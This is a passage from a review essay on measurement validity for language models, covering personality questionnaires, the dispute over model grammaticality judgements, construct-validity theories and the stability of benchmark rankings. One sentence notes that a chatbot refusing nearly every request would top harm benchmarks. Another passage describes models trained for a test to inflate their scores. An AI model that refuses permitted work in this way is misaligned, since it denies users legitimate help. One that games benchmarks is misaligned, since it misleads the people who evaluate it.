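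Three of the four models met the usual standards of convergent validity, but Llama 2 did not. The procedure may have helped them. If the planted answer gives a top rating for usefulness, a plausible continuation will rate the other usefulness items highly too. This would explain why GPT-4o's answers about usefulness were even more consistent than people's (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for people).

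Li and colleagues also report predictive validity, but they mean that some survey answers predict others, and they did not check what anyone bought. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use explained 44.3 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's stated intention to buy, and 59.9 percent in people's. Ease of use had the larger weight for people (0.65, against 0.22 for usefulness), while usefulness had the larger weight for GPT-4o (0.46 against 0.30) and the other three models. The researchers count this as agreement because all the weights are positive and statistically significant, but a shop that relied on GPT-4o's answers would prioritize usefulness when ease of use matters more to people.

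| | Jung and colleagues | Serapio-García and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The model | The character that one model plays | The planted first answer |
| What the scores have to predict | Letters, housing advice and moral advice | Other questionnaires, and posts written in character | Other answers in the same survey |
| Result | No useful match | Good for large, instruction-tuned models | Mostly within the usual limits |

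The results are compatible, because a model's questionnaire answers can be coherent without predicting its ordinary behavior. Serapio-García accepts that prediction must be tested separately. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, he describes his method partly as a way to find out how well an evaluation predicts real behavior.

### One test taker or many?

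The three studies also define a test taker differently. Factor analysis, like Cronbach's alpha, needs test takers whose answers vary. Running one model repeatedly adds little variety, since Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature or random seed hardly changed the answers.

The researcher chooses the personas that supply the variation. Suppose half of them are kind, organized nurses and half are rude, careless burglars. Kindness and organization will look like a single trait. If the researcher adds equal numbers of careless nurses and organized burglars, they will look like two traits. When psychologists validate a test on people, they try to draw a sample that represents a known population, such as American adults, but nobody has defined a population that a model's personas represent.

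A model might still reproduce the human factors when given a sensible set of personas. That would show that it had learned how traits go together in people, which is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it would not show that the model itself has five personality traits.

The factors found in people's answers often do not appear in models' answers at all. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a study by Sanne Peereboom and colleagues in which models' answers to personality tests produced arbitrary factors. These mostly separated items by whether agreement raised or lowered the score. Tom Sühr and colleagues found models that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

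A general tendency to agree can produce both results. Let $T$ be how talkative a test taker is and $A$ how readily the test taker agrees with any statement. Ignoring other influences, the answer to "I am talkative" is $A+T$ and the answer to "I am quiet" is $A-T$. If $A$ and $T$ are unrelated, the correlation between the two answers is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)-\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(T)}.$$

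If people vary more in talkativeness than in their tendency to agree with statements, say with variances of 3 and 1, the correlation between calling oneself talkative and calling oneself quiet is −0.5, as a psychologist would expect. If the variances are swapped, the correlation is +0.5, so people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves quiet. A factor analysis of such data mainly picks up the tendency to agree. The total score doesn't reveal this problem. A test taker who strongly agrees with both items gets 5 for one and, after the usual reversal, 1 for the other, and the average of 3 looks like a moderately talkative personality.

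High correlations between two questionnaires do not rule this out. Serapio-García and colleagues examined the factor structure only in an exploratory analysis. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha because they treated each model as an individual and saw no clear way to build a sample. This is sensible for checking whether one model's answers are stable. But their correlations still use the 17 models as a small sample, so choosing different models could change them.

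Comparing a model's average score with people's also requires *measurement invariance*, which means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer. Suppose a model moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" at a lower level of the trait than people do. An average of 4.6 for the model and 3.9 for people may then reflect only a difference in how they use the scale. For such scales, Lin would require evidence that the thresholds between answers match before anyone interprets the gap.

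Researchers who want models to stand in for human participants also need the spread of scores and the relations between traits to match those in human data. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated personality data with answers from 111 Italian university students. They answer their title's question with "Maybe not yet" and call their results cautionary evidence.

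### Competence and performance

Ability tests raise a different problem, which is that people can fail them despite having the knowledge being tested. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. "The letter that the lawyer who the bank hired wrote was missing a page" is grammatical, but many readers lose track of who did what. With a pencil and more time, most would probably work it out, because they know the grammar and failed at first only because of limited memory.

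*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's argument that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because researchers may give the two a task in different ways. It also cites Hu and Frank's finding that a task's side demands can hide what a model can do.

Psychologists who study young children have long had to work out whether a child fails a test because they lack the ability being tested or for some other reason. In one well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the box" may not understand that Sally can be wrong, or may have forgotten the story. The psychologist can check the child's memory by asking where the marble was at first and where it is now. A simpler story also reduces the load on memory. When psychologists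 compare two groups, both should get the same instructions and practice.

The same controls can expose success that comes from a shortcut. Lin cites an altered story of this type on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to 0 when an object was placed *on* a box instead of *in* it. Someone who saw only the first version would have concluded that the model understood other people's beliefs.

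The choice of people to compare a model with also matters. *Language models and psychological sciences* cites a finding that about 20 percent of people think 400 is "more even" than 798, though researchers sometimes assume that human performance is perfect. Such errors are a defect in an assistant but could be a strength in a model of human thinking, if they are the errors people make. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* cites a study of reasoning puzzles in which models made different kinds of mistakes than people did.

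### The dispute over grammaticality

A dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* over whether language models know English grammar centered on competence and performance. It began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), which tested two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. All three models are now only of historical interest, but the argument over method still applies.

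The test covered eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adverbs and clauses nested inside other clauses, and used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The researchers asked every model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English, which gave 2,400 answers. Overall accuracy was 57.2 percent, little better than guessing, and 74.7 percent of the answers were "yes".

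Half of the sentences were grammatical, so the published figures are enough to calculate the share of "yes" answers each model gave to grammatical sentences ($H$) and to ungrammatical ones ($F$). The overall share of "yes" answers is $(H+F)/2$, and the accuracy is $(H+1-F)/2$.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical sentences ($H$) | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
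| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

All three models said "yes" somewhat more often when it was the right answer. Psychologists separate this sensitivity from a bias toward "yes" with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity as

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The three values are about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the models would have scored only about 59, 63 and 59 percent without any bias. The yes-bias is therefore not the main reason for the low accuracy.

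The models were also inconsistent. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more common answer. Eighty native English speakers were more accurate and more consistent on the ungrammatical sentences, and they improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked human-like knowledge of grammar. But each person made 100 judgments about sentences from just one of the eight phenomena, whereas the models got all eight mixed together. This may have made it easier for people to notice what distinguished the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

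Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that people can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules. A model might likewise follow a rule in its predictions and still fumble a question about what is "grammatically correct". They paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, as in "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" (an invented example). They then compared the *surprisal* of the two sentences,

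$$S(x)=-\sum_i\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

which is higher the less probable the model finds the words $w_i$ in their order. A model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal. Both versions of GPT-3 scored at or near 100 percent on every phenomenon except nested clauses, where people's own accuracy was only 47.1 percent. The difference in surprisal also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

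Hu and colleagues questioned the answer key too. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of participants accepted sentences of this kind. The key also counts "themselves" for one person as an error, though some speakers use it that way. A model that agreed with these speakers would lose points for judging sentences as they do.

Hu and colleagues also found that the instructions had differed: people pressed one of two keys, while the models could answer freely and the original researchers coded their replies. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as people, the yes-bias disappeared in text-davinci-003 but not in text-davinci-002. Both models stayed close to chance, as the signal detection estimate would suggest. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people by the original answer key.

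The first group answered in Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), *Reply to Hu et al*. They objected that Hu and colleagues had replaced a judgement about one sentence with a choice between two, a choice the human participants were never given. If surprisal reflects grammar, they argued, some surprisal cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff classified only 60 percent of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003. They also found that Hu and colleagues had coded answers generously in the new prompting test. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", they accepted the final C as the code for "correct".

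The coding complaint is fair, although one example does not show how much the coding changed the results. The cutoff test is less convincing because surprisal also depends on how long a sentence is and how common its words are. Two invented pairs illustrate this.

| Pair | Surprisal of the grammatical sentence | Surprisal of the ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with common words | 20 | 30 |
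| Long, with rare words | 60 | 70 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet no single cutoff classifies more than three of the four sentences correctly. With many pairs of very different lengths, the best cutoff could do little better than chance even if the model ranked every pair correctly. Chomsky made a related point in the 1950s with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that hardly anyone would have had reason to say. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) builds a theory on the distinction between a sentence's message and its form. The theory predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message, and that this link is weaker for less closely matched pairs.

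Even a model that had learned the rules would therefore be expected to show the overlap that Leivada and colleagues found. But they are right that one cannot determine from probability alone whether a single sentence is grammatical.

### What each method measures

Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared the two methods, and a third that falls between them, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. The third method asks about each sentence of a pair separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes". Suppose these are 0.95 for the grammatical sentence and 0.85 for the ungrammatical one. The model would normally say "yes" to both, so it would get one of the two judgements wrong, but comparing the probabilities would still pick out the grammatical sentence.

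| Method | What success requires | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of two sentences | The model finds the grammatical one more probable | Its predictions are sensitive to the rule |
| Compare the probabilities of "Yes" | The model also connects the sentence with the question | Its judgements are sensitive to the rule, even if it is biased |
| Ask for a yes-or-no answer | The model also draws the line between "yes" and "no" in a sensible place | Users can rely on its judgements |

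The further down the table a method is, the more it requires besides grammar. A model can pass the first test and fail the last, as text-davinci-003 did, and both results can be correct. The two groups disagreed over which test shows "human-like knowledge of grammar", and more answers from the same models could not have settled that.

Dentella and colleagues expect such knowledge to appear as accurate, stable judgements, since linguists use people's judgements to find out what they know. They reject the suggestion that the models misunderstood the task, partly because none of them returned an error message, but this is weak evidence because models often answer questions they have misinterpreted. Their better argument is that if defenders of the models can dismiss any test that people pass and models fail, the claim of human-like ability becomes impossible to refute.

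The two groups could have addressed this worry by agreeing on the controls before seeing any results. People and models would have judged the same single sentences and chosen between the same pairs, with the same instructions and the same mix of phenomena. The groups would also have needed to decide whether the right answer is what a grammar book prescribes or what most speakers accept.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which applies the pair test to many languages, counts how often a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It also records the margin, $\log p(s^+)-\log p(s^-)$, where $s^+$ is the grammatical sentence and $s^-$ the ungrammatical one. The paper says that the best way to test instruction-tuned models is still debated. When a commercial chatbot's sentence probabilities are hidden, researchers can only ask it for its judgments.

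A company that sells a grammar checker should ask the model whether sentences are grammatical, because its customers will see those judgements. A linguist who wants to know what a model has learned from text should compare the probabilities it gives to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. A model that wrongly accepts an ungrammatical sentence when asked may still have learned the rule.

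## What makes a score valid

The two sides in the grammar dispute disagreed about what a test result must show to count as evidence of grammatical knowledge. Psychologists have argued about the same question for tests in general since the 1950s, and three of their theories are especially influential. Freiesleben (2026) compares them in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and asks which one suits language models. A hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, which its makers call a test of reasoning, illustrates how the theories differ.

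### Three theories of validity

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a set of expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. *ALIGNS* (2025), a paper on building such networks with a language model, quotes their claim that we could say what anxiety is once "we know all of the laws involving it".

Under this theory, the makers should draw the network before they write any puzzles. Freiesleben takes his from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three layers. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. The makers would then have four jobs:

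1. Write a separate benchmark for each narrow task. Check that it samples the task well, that the models have not seen the items, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any outcome people will use it to predict.
2. Combine the task scores into a weighted average, the reasoning score.
3. Check that this score correlates across models with working memory, and does not correlate with emotional intelligence, as the network predicts.
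4. If the predictions fail, revise the benchmarks or the network.

The 1,000 logic puzzles would fall short at the first step, because they cover only one of the narrow tasks that make up reasoning.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Suppose a law firm lets a model check contracts because it scored 90 percent on the puzzles. The firm is assuming that the answer key is right, that the model would do as well on other puzzles of the same kind, that success with puzzles carries over to contracts, and that using the model will do more good than harm. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the firm probably has the least evidence that success with puzzles carries over to contracts. Researchers disagree about whether the assumption about good and harm is part of validity. The same score could be adequate for a puzzle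 magazine that wants a model to check its solutions.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a simpler and stricter theory, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Under this theory, the makers of a reasoning test would have to show that models have something that deserves to be called reasoning, and that having more of it causes higher scores. Correlations with other tests would not be enough, because model size could raise scores on all of them.

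The theories can lead to different verdicts on the same benchmark. Suppose the puzzle scores reliably predict which models check contracts accurately, but only because larger models do better at both. Under Kane's theory, the firm could still use the scores to choose a model. Under Borsboom's, the benchmark would not be a valid test of reasoning. Under Cronbach and Meehl's, the verdict would depend on whether the other expected correlations appeared.

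### The case for networks, and the replies

Freiesleben prefers networks, largely because of shortcomings in the other two theories. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, rather than to behave in ways people associate with reasoning. Someone who accepts Borsboom's theory must either supply strong evidence that the attribute exists or stop talking about models' abilities, even though people find such talk useful for predicting what models do. A weaker version of the theory would equate the ability with the behavior, but this would amount to a network, because a model's behavior on one test does not cause its behavior on another.

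He objects that Messick and Kane's argument from a score to a use explains little about what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that claims about abstract constructs typically need a network. The meaning matters because people who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to have the other abilities of a person who reasons well, including a good memory and broad knowledge.

Borsboom replies that few psychological terms, if any, have a network specific enough to identify them. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks may be thin because it is hard to test the same people on many things, whereas it is easy to give a model more benchmarks. More data would only partly solve the problem. Freiesleben's example specifies only that reasoning correlates positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence, and a test of mathematical knowledge might show the same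 pattern. Even a full set of correlations can fit several descriptions of the underlying abilities, as with the rotated factors. Benchmark makers could make the network more specific by predicting how large each correlation should be.

A network borrowed from human psychology may also be wrong for models. Ilić and Gignac could not fit a theory of this kind to the scores of 591 models. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in models than in people, and he cites work suggesting that models can combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory. When scores don't match the network, the fault could lie in the benchmark or in the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But a team that always blames the benchmark will never discover that the human network doesn't fit models. If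 the team changes the network instead, "reasoning" no longer means what it means for people, and keeping that meaning was the reason for borrowing the network.

Borsboom's theory could become easier to apply as interpretability research advances. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a model that produce particular behavior, and have found mechanisms for narrow things such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Freiesleben considers these findings too fragmentary to support claims about anything as broad as reasoning. But models suit Borsboom's theory better than people do in one respect, because researchers can run the experiment Kearns suggested, weakening the parts that seem to produce an ability to see which scores fall. That would supply causal evidence of a kind that none of the results Freiesleben cites provides.

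Until such evidence exists, a benchmark's makers can reasonably use a network to judge what they may call the benchmark, provided the network includes behavior outside tests. Jung and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as people's do, but did not track the models' behavior. For a decision like the law firm's, Kane's approach is more useful because it focuses on the step with the least evidence. Freiesleben also expects that considering the legal and ethical implications of scores will require Messick's and Kane's theories as well as the network theory.

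### Separating the construct from the format

A team can check part of a network with the *multitrait-multimethod table*, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Two scores may correlate because they measure the same construct or because they use the same method. To separate these two causes, the team measures at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other.

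Suppose a team measures social bias and reading comprehension in a large sample of unrelated models, testing each trait with both multiple-choice questions and free-text answers. Higher scores are better on all four tests, so a high bias score means few biased answers. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in parentheses are the tests' reliabilities.

| | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, free text | Reading, multiple choice | Reading, free text |
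|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Bias, free text | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.38 | 0.28 | (0.80) | |
| Reading, free text | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

These correlations support the bias metric. The two bias tests correlate at 0.70 even though their formats differ, which is convergent evidence. Bias and reading scores correlate at only 0.38 within a format and 0.28 across formats, which is discriminant evidence. A correlation of zero would be unlikely, since bias tests such as BBQ also require reading.

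Now suppose the same team had got these results instead.

| | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, free text | Reading, multiple choice | Reading, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Bias, free text | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.65 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Reading, free text | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

Here the format affects the scores more than the construct does. The multiple-choice bias test correlates at 0.65 with the multiple-choice reading test but only at 0.25 with the free-text bias test. Some models may tend to pick the first option, which would hurt them on both multiple-choice tests. A judge that favors long answers would help wordy models on both free-text tests. A team that used only multiple-choice tests would see the 0.65 and might conclude that bias depends heavily on reading. The reliabilities are as high as before,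 so repeating the tests would not expose the problem.

A simple model shows how much of each score comes from the format. Suppose a share $t$ of a score's variance comes from the construct, a share $m$ from the format, and the rest from error. Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between the two constructs, and assume that the formats are unrelated to each other and to the constructs. The expected correlations are then

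$$\begin{aligned}
\text{same construct, different formats:}\quad & t\\
\text{different constructs, same format:}\quad & \varphi t+m\\
\text{different constructs, different formats:}\quad & \varphi t
\end{aligned}$$

In the first table, $t$ is 0.70 and $m$ is $0.38-0.28=0.10$. In the second, $t$ is 0.25 and $m$ is $0.65-0.10=0.55$. The correlation between the constructs, $\varphi$, is 0.4 in both cases ($0.28/0.70$ and $0.10/0.25$), so bias and reading are equally related and only the quality of the tests differs.

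A table like this would help interpret BenchMIRT's finding that BBQ scores track reasoning, because a shared answer format could explain part of the overlap.

The method works only if the formats really differ. If the free-text test repeats the multiple-choice questions without the options, an ambiguous question will affect both tests and raise the correlation between them. Correlations also don't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. If every model's bias score were 20 points too high, neither table would change.

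### Rankings that survive new data

Many machine learning researchers could accept that last limitation, because they mainly want to know which model is better. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's description of benchmarks as the field's "iron rule", under which a new method has to beat the best existing score. Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks, including the ethical objections, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Quanta Magazine.

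Hardt explains why in an essay with the same title as the book, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets away, but they put them online and tuned model after model against them. This should have ruined the results, yet image recognition made real progress in the 2010s. Hardt argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that rankings often carry over to new data when scores do not.

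The evidence for this is good in image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test set with 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowdworkers check the labels. The table gives results for five of the models they tested.

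| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, equal to about five years of progress, but the order hardly changed except among models with nearly equal scores. The new accuracy was roughly

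$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{original}-20.2,$$

so a lead of 10 points on the old test became a lead of about 11 on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, the latest models should have lost the most, and they lost the least. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly.

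Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much larger change in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but chose different categories and had software select the images by their captions, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on each dataset, with the same tuning budget for each design. Accuracies ranged from about 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet and from about 40 to 60 percent on ImageNot, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. Because these designs span a decade of large improvements, their order was easier to preserve than it would be for models with similar accuracy.

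*SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for bibliographic tasks, ranks 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare. In an early test with fewer models, its ranking for classifying texts by subject correlated at 0.877 and 0.777 with rankings on two collections of real data. The rankings on the two real collections correlated more closely with each other, at 0.958.

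Rankings can survive even careless labeling. Suppose a tenth of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong at random. A model that answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly will then score

$$0.9a+0.1(1-a)=0.1+0.8a.$$

If 10 percent of the labels on a two-choice test were wrong at random, models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent would score 82 and 74 percent. Both scores would be too low, but the models would still be in the right order. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work by Hardt's group, reports that when raters are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect only one label per item. The money saved can go toward more items. Single labels suit a benchmark that only has to rank models, but a psychologist who wants to know how harmful each reply is would ask several raters about each one. The argument for single labels fails if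 the errors favor some models, as they would if a judge model gave higher scores to its own company's style.

### Where the rankings break down

Hardt identifies three ways language models disrupt this pattern. One is that only a model's developer knows what it was trained on. An otherwise weaker model may score higher because it was trained more for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such training may explain why one family of models seems better than another. They propose giving every model the same test-specific training before evaluating it.

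*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compares how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models before and after every model is trained on the same examples for each benchmark. It measures agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52 for the models as released, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of model pairs. After the training, it rose to 0.76, or about 88 percent of pairs.

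| Benchmarks compared | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs, so unequal practice probably explains much of the earlier disagreement. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes consistent rankings easier to get. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where training behaved oddly, for instance because many models failed to improve.

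More importantly, equal training measures what a model could do after adaptation, which matters to a company that plans to train the model further. Someone who will use the model as released needs to know how it performs now, including whatever it gained from practice. The method also requires a set of training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs only one example from the benchmark plus unlabeled questions. That version also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together. Both versions require training the model, which outsiders often cannot do with commercial models.

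Another problem is that language model leaderboards combine many tasks. Hardt compares them to elections, where every way of combining votes has drawbacks. For example, adding weak models can change which strong model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them. When only these two compete, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. They rank below both A and B on the first two tasks, but beat A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

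| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this, but then the tasks with the widest spread of scores would have the most influence.

Hardt's last concern is that models are becoming more capable than the people who evaluate them. Models can replace people as judges, but they are biased in their own favor. Statisticians can correct this bias with a small set of human labels. However, when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, using the judge saves at most half of the human labels that would otherwise be needed, even with the best correction.

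### Which uses need more than a ranking

*Compass and Certificate*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, compares a benchmark to a compass when people use it to rank models, and to a certificate when they use it to judge how well a model performs. The philosopher Michael Scriven drew a similar distinction in the 1960s between *formative* evaluation, which helps people improve something during development, and *summative* evaluation, which judges whether the finished thing works. Some questions fall between ranking models and judging how well one performs, because they depend on the size of a difference in scores.

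| Question | What the score has to get right |
|---|---|
| Which of two training methods should we keep? | The order |
| Is the better model worth twice the price? | The size of the difference |
| Is progress speeding up? | Differences in a constant unit |
| Does the chatbot demean people in fewer than 5 percent of replies? | The level |

Whether progress is slowing can depend on how it is measured. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 80 to 90 percent one year and to 95 percent the next, progress has slowed when measured in points, from 10 to 5, but stayed steady when measured by errors, which halved both times. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that such trends mean little unless the scores have natural units, which most do not.

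A test can rank chatbots correctly and still be wrong about which ones meet a safety threshold. Suppose four chatbots demean people in 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent of test replies, and every rate is three times as high in real use. The order stays the same. But under a limit of 5 percent, two chatbots pass on the test, and none would pass on their real rates of 6, 12, 18 and 24 percent. Image classifiers lost 11 points or more of accuracy even on a careful copy of ImageNet's test set, so a rate measured on a test may not hold in real use. To defend a threshold, a team has to sample from the situations it cares about and compare test results with what happens after release.

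A ranking can also be stable but reflect the wrong property. A chatbot that refuses nearly every request would rank first on many benchmarks of harmful requests, and new data would confirm its position. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against taking their result as evidence that benchmarks are valid measures of a model's capabilities. This mistake is less likely in image classification, where the test closely resembles the job. A ranking of models by "reasoning" or "bias" still needs evidence that the scores reflect that construct, such as a multitrait-multimethod table.

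### Psychology's own record

Asking benchmark makers for all this may seem unfair, because psychologists often don't do it themselves. Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, checked 15 questionnaires containing 26 separate scales, with data from 144,496 sessions. They applied four kinds of check:

- internal consistency
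- test-retest reliability, both immediately and after a delay
- factor structure, meaning whether the answers group together as the scale's design says they should
- measurement invariance across age groups and genders

Eighty-eight percent of the scales looked good when judged by internal consistency alone, which is the most common practice, but only 4 percent, or one scale in 26, passed every check. Scales were more likely to fail the checks that published papers report less often. Hussey and Hughes suspect that some researchers choose which checks to run or report so that a measure looks valid, which they call "v-hacking".

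The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack rejected the article's conclusion before it was published, in a 2019 post on his blog Replication Index titled *Hidden Invalidity of Personality Measures*. He objected that Hussey and Hughes ignored convergent and discriminant validity, and that their test of factor structure was too simple. It assumed that only the intended trait makes answers to different items correlate, and so left out the general tendency to agree. Such a test can find a poor fit even if the total scores are mostly sound, because items such as "I am quiet" are usually reverse-scored, which already reduces the effect of that tendency on the totals.

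Schimmack analyzed another large set of personality data and allowed for both this tendency and people's tendency to describe themselves favorably. The five total scores then correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with the traits they were meant to measure, so the traits accounted for roughly 62 to 79 percent of the variance in the scores. This is a good reason not to treat the 4 percent as the share of psychological scales worth using. But he used a different questionnaire, and his defense covers only the five personality traits, not the rest of the 26 scales.

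His results also show that a sound scale can give a misleading difference between groups. Women scored higher than men on agreeableness by 0.80 standard deviations in his analysis, but by only 0.56 in the ordinary total scores, partly because men described themselves more favorably.

Other areas of psychology have trouble defining what they measure. According to *Measurement Matters*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, researchers have developed more than 280 scales for the severity of depression. The common ones together cover more than 50 symptoms, with little overlap between scales.

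This record is a reason not to borrow a psychological test on reputation alone. It is a weaker argument against the standards themselves, since Hussey and Hughes found the problems by applying them. Benchmark makers can also run many of the checks more easily, because they can retest a model in hours without recruiting participants again.

Researchers can guard against v-hacking by choosing the pass mark in advance. *SHELF* had already found that its ranking for classification agreed with the rankings on real data. Before trying three other versions of the task, it recorded a rule for claiming that the agreement was general. The correlation had to be at least 0.6, with an interval that excluded zero, against both real collections in at least three of the four versions. All four passed.

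## Value judgements in metrics

SHELF recorded its pass mark in advance, which stops a team from changing the mark to suit its results. The team still has to choose the mark, and for a metric of harm or bias that choice is partly moral.

The makers of a metric make value judgements when they decide which construct is worth measuring, whose judgement sets the standard, how much each kind of error counts, and what the score is for. The metric is ethically grounded if they can defend these decisions. A test of arithmetic can therefore be ethically grounded even when a test of fairness is not.

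Researchers choose which construct to measure before they collect any data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, describes a comparison between medical benchmarks and the tasks that clinicians wanted help with. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) point out that computer vision researchers have often tested models on putting makeup on women's faces and changing women's trousers into miniskirts.

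The people who write a metric's definition and label its items set the standard. If a team decides to protect women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, it gives other groups lower priority, which Wallach and colleagues warn could reinforce existing inequities. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a study of 20 question-answering datasets. Several had too many questions about men and Western places, so a model could score well on them and still know little about non-Western places such as Lagos.

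### Weighing two kinds of error

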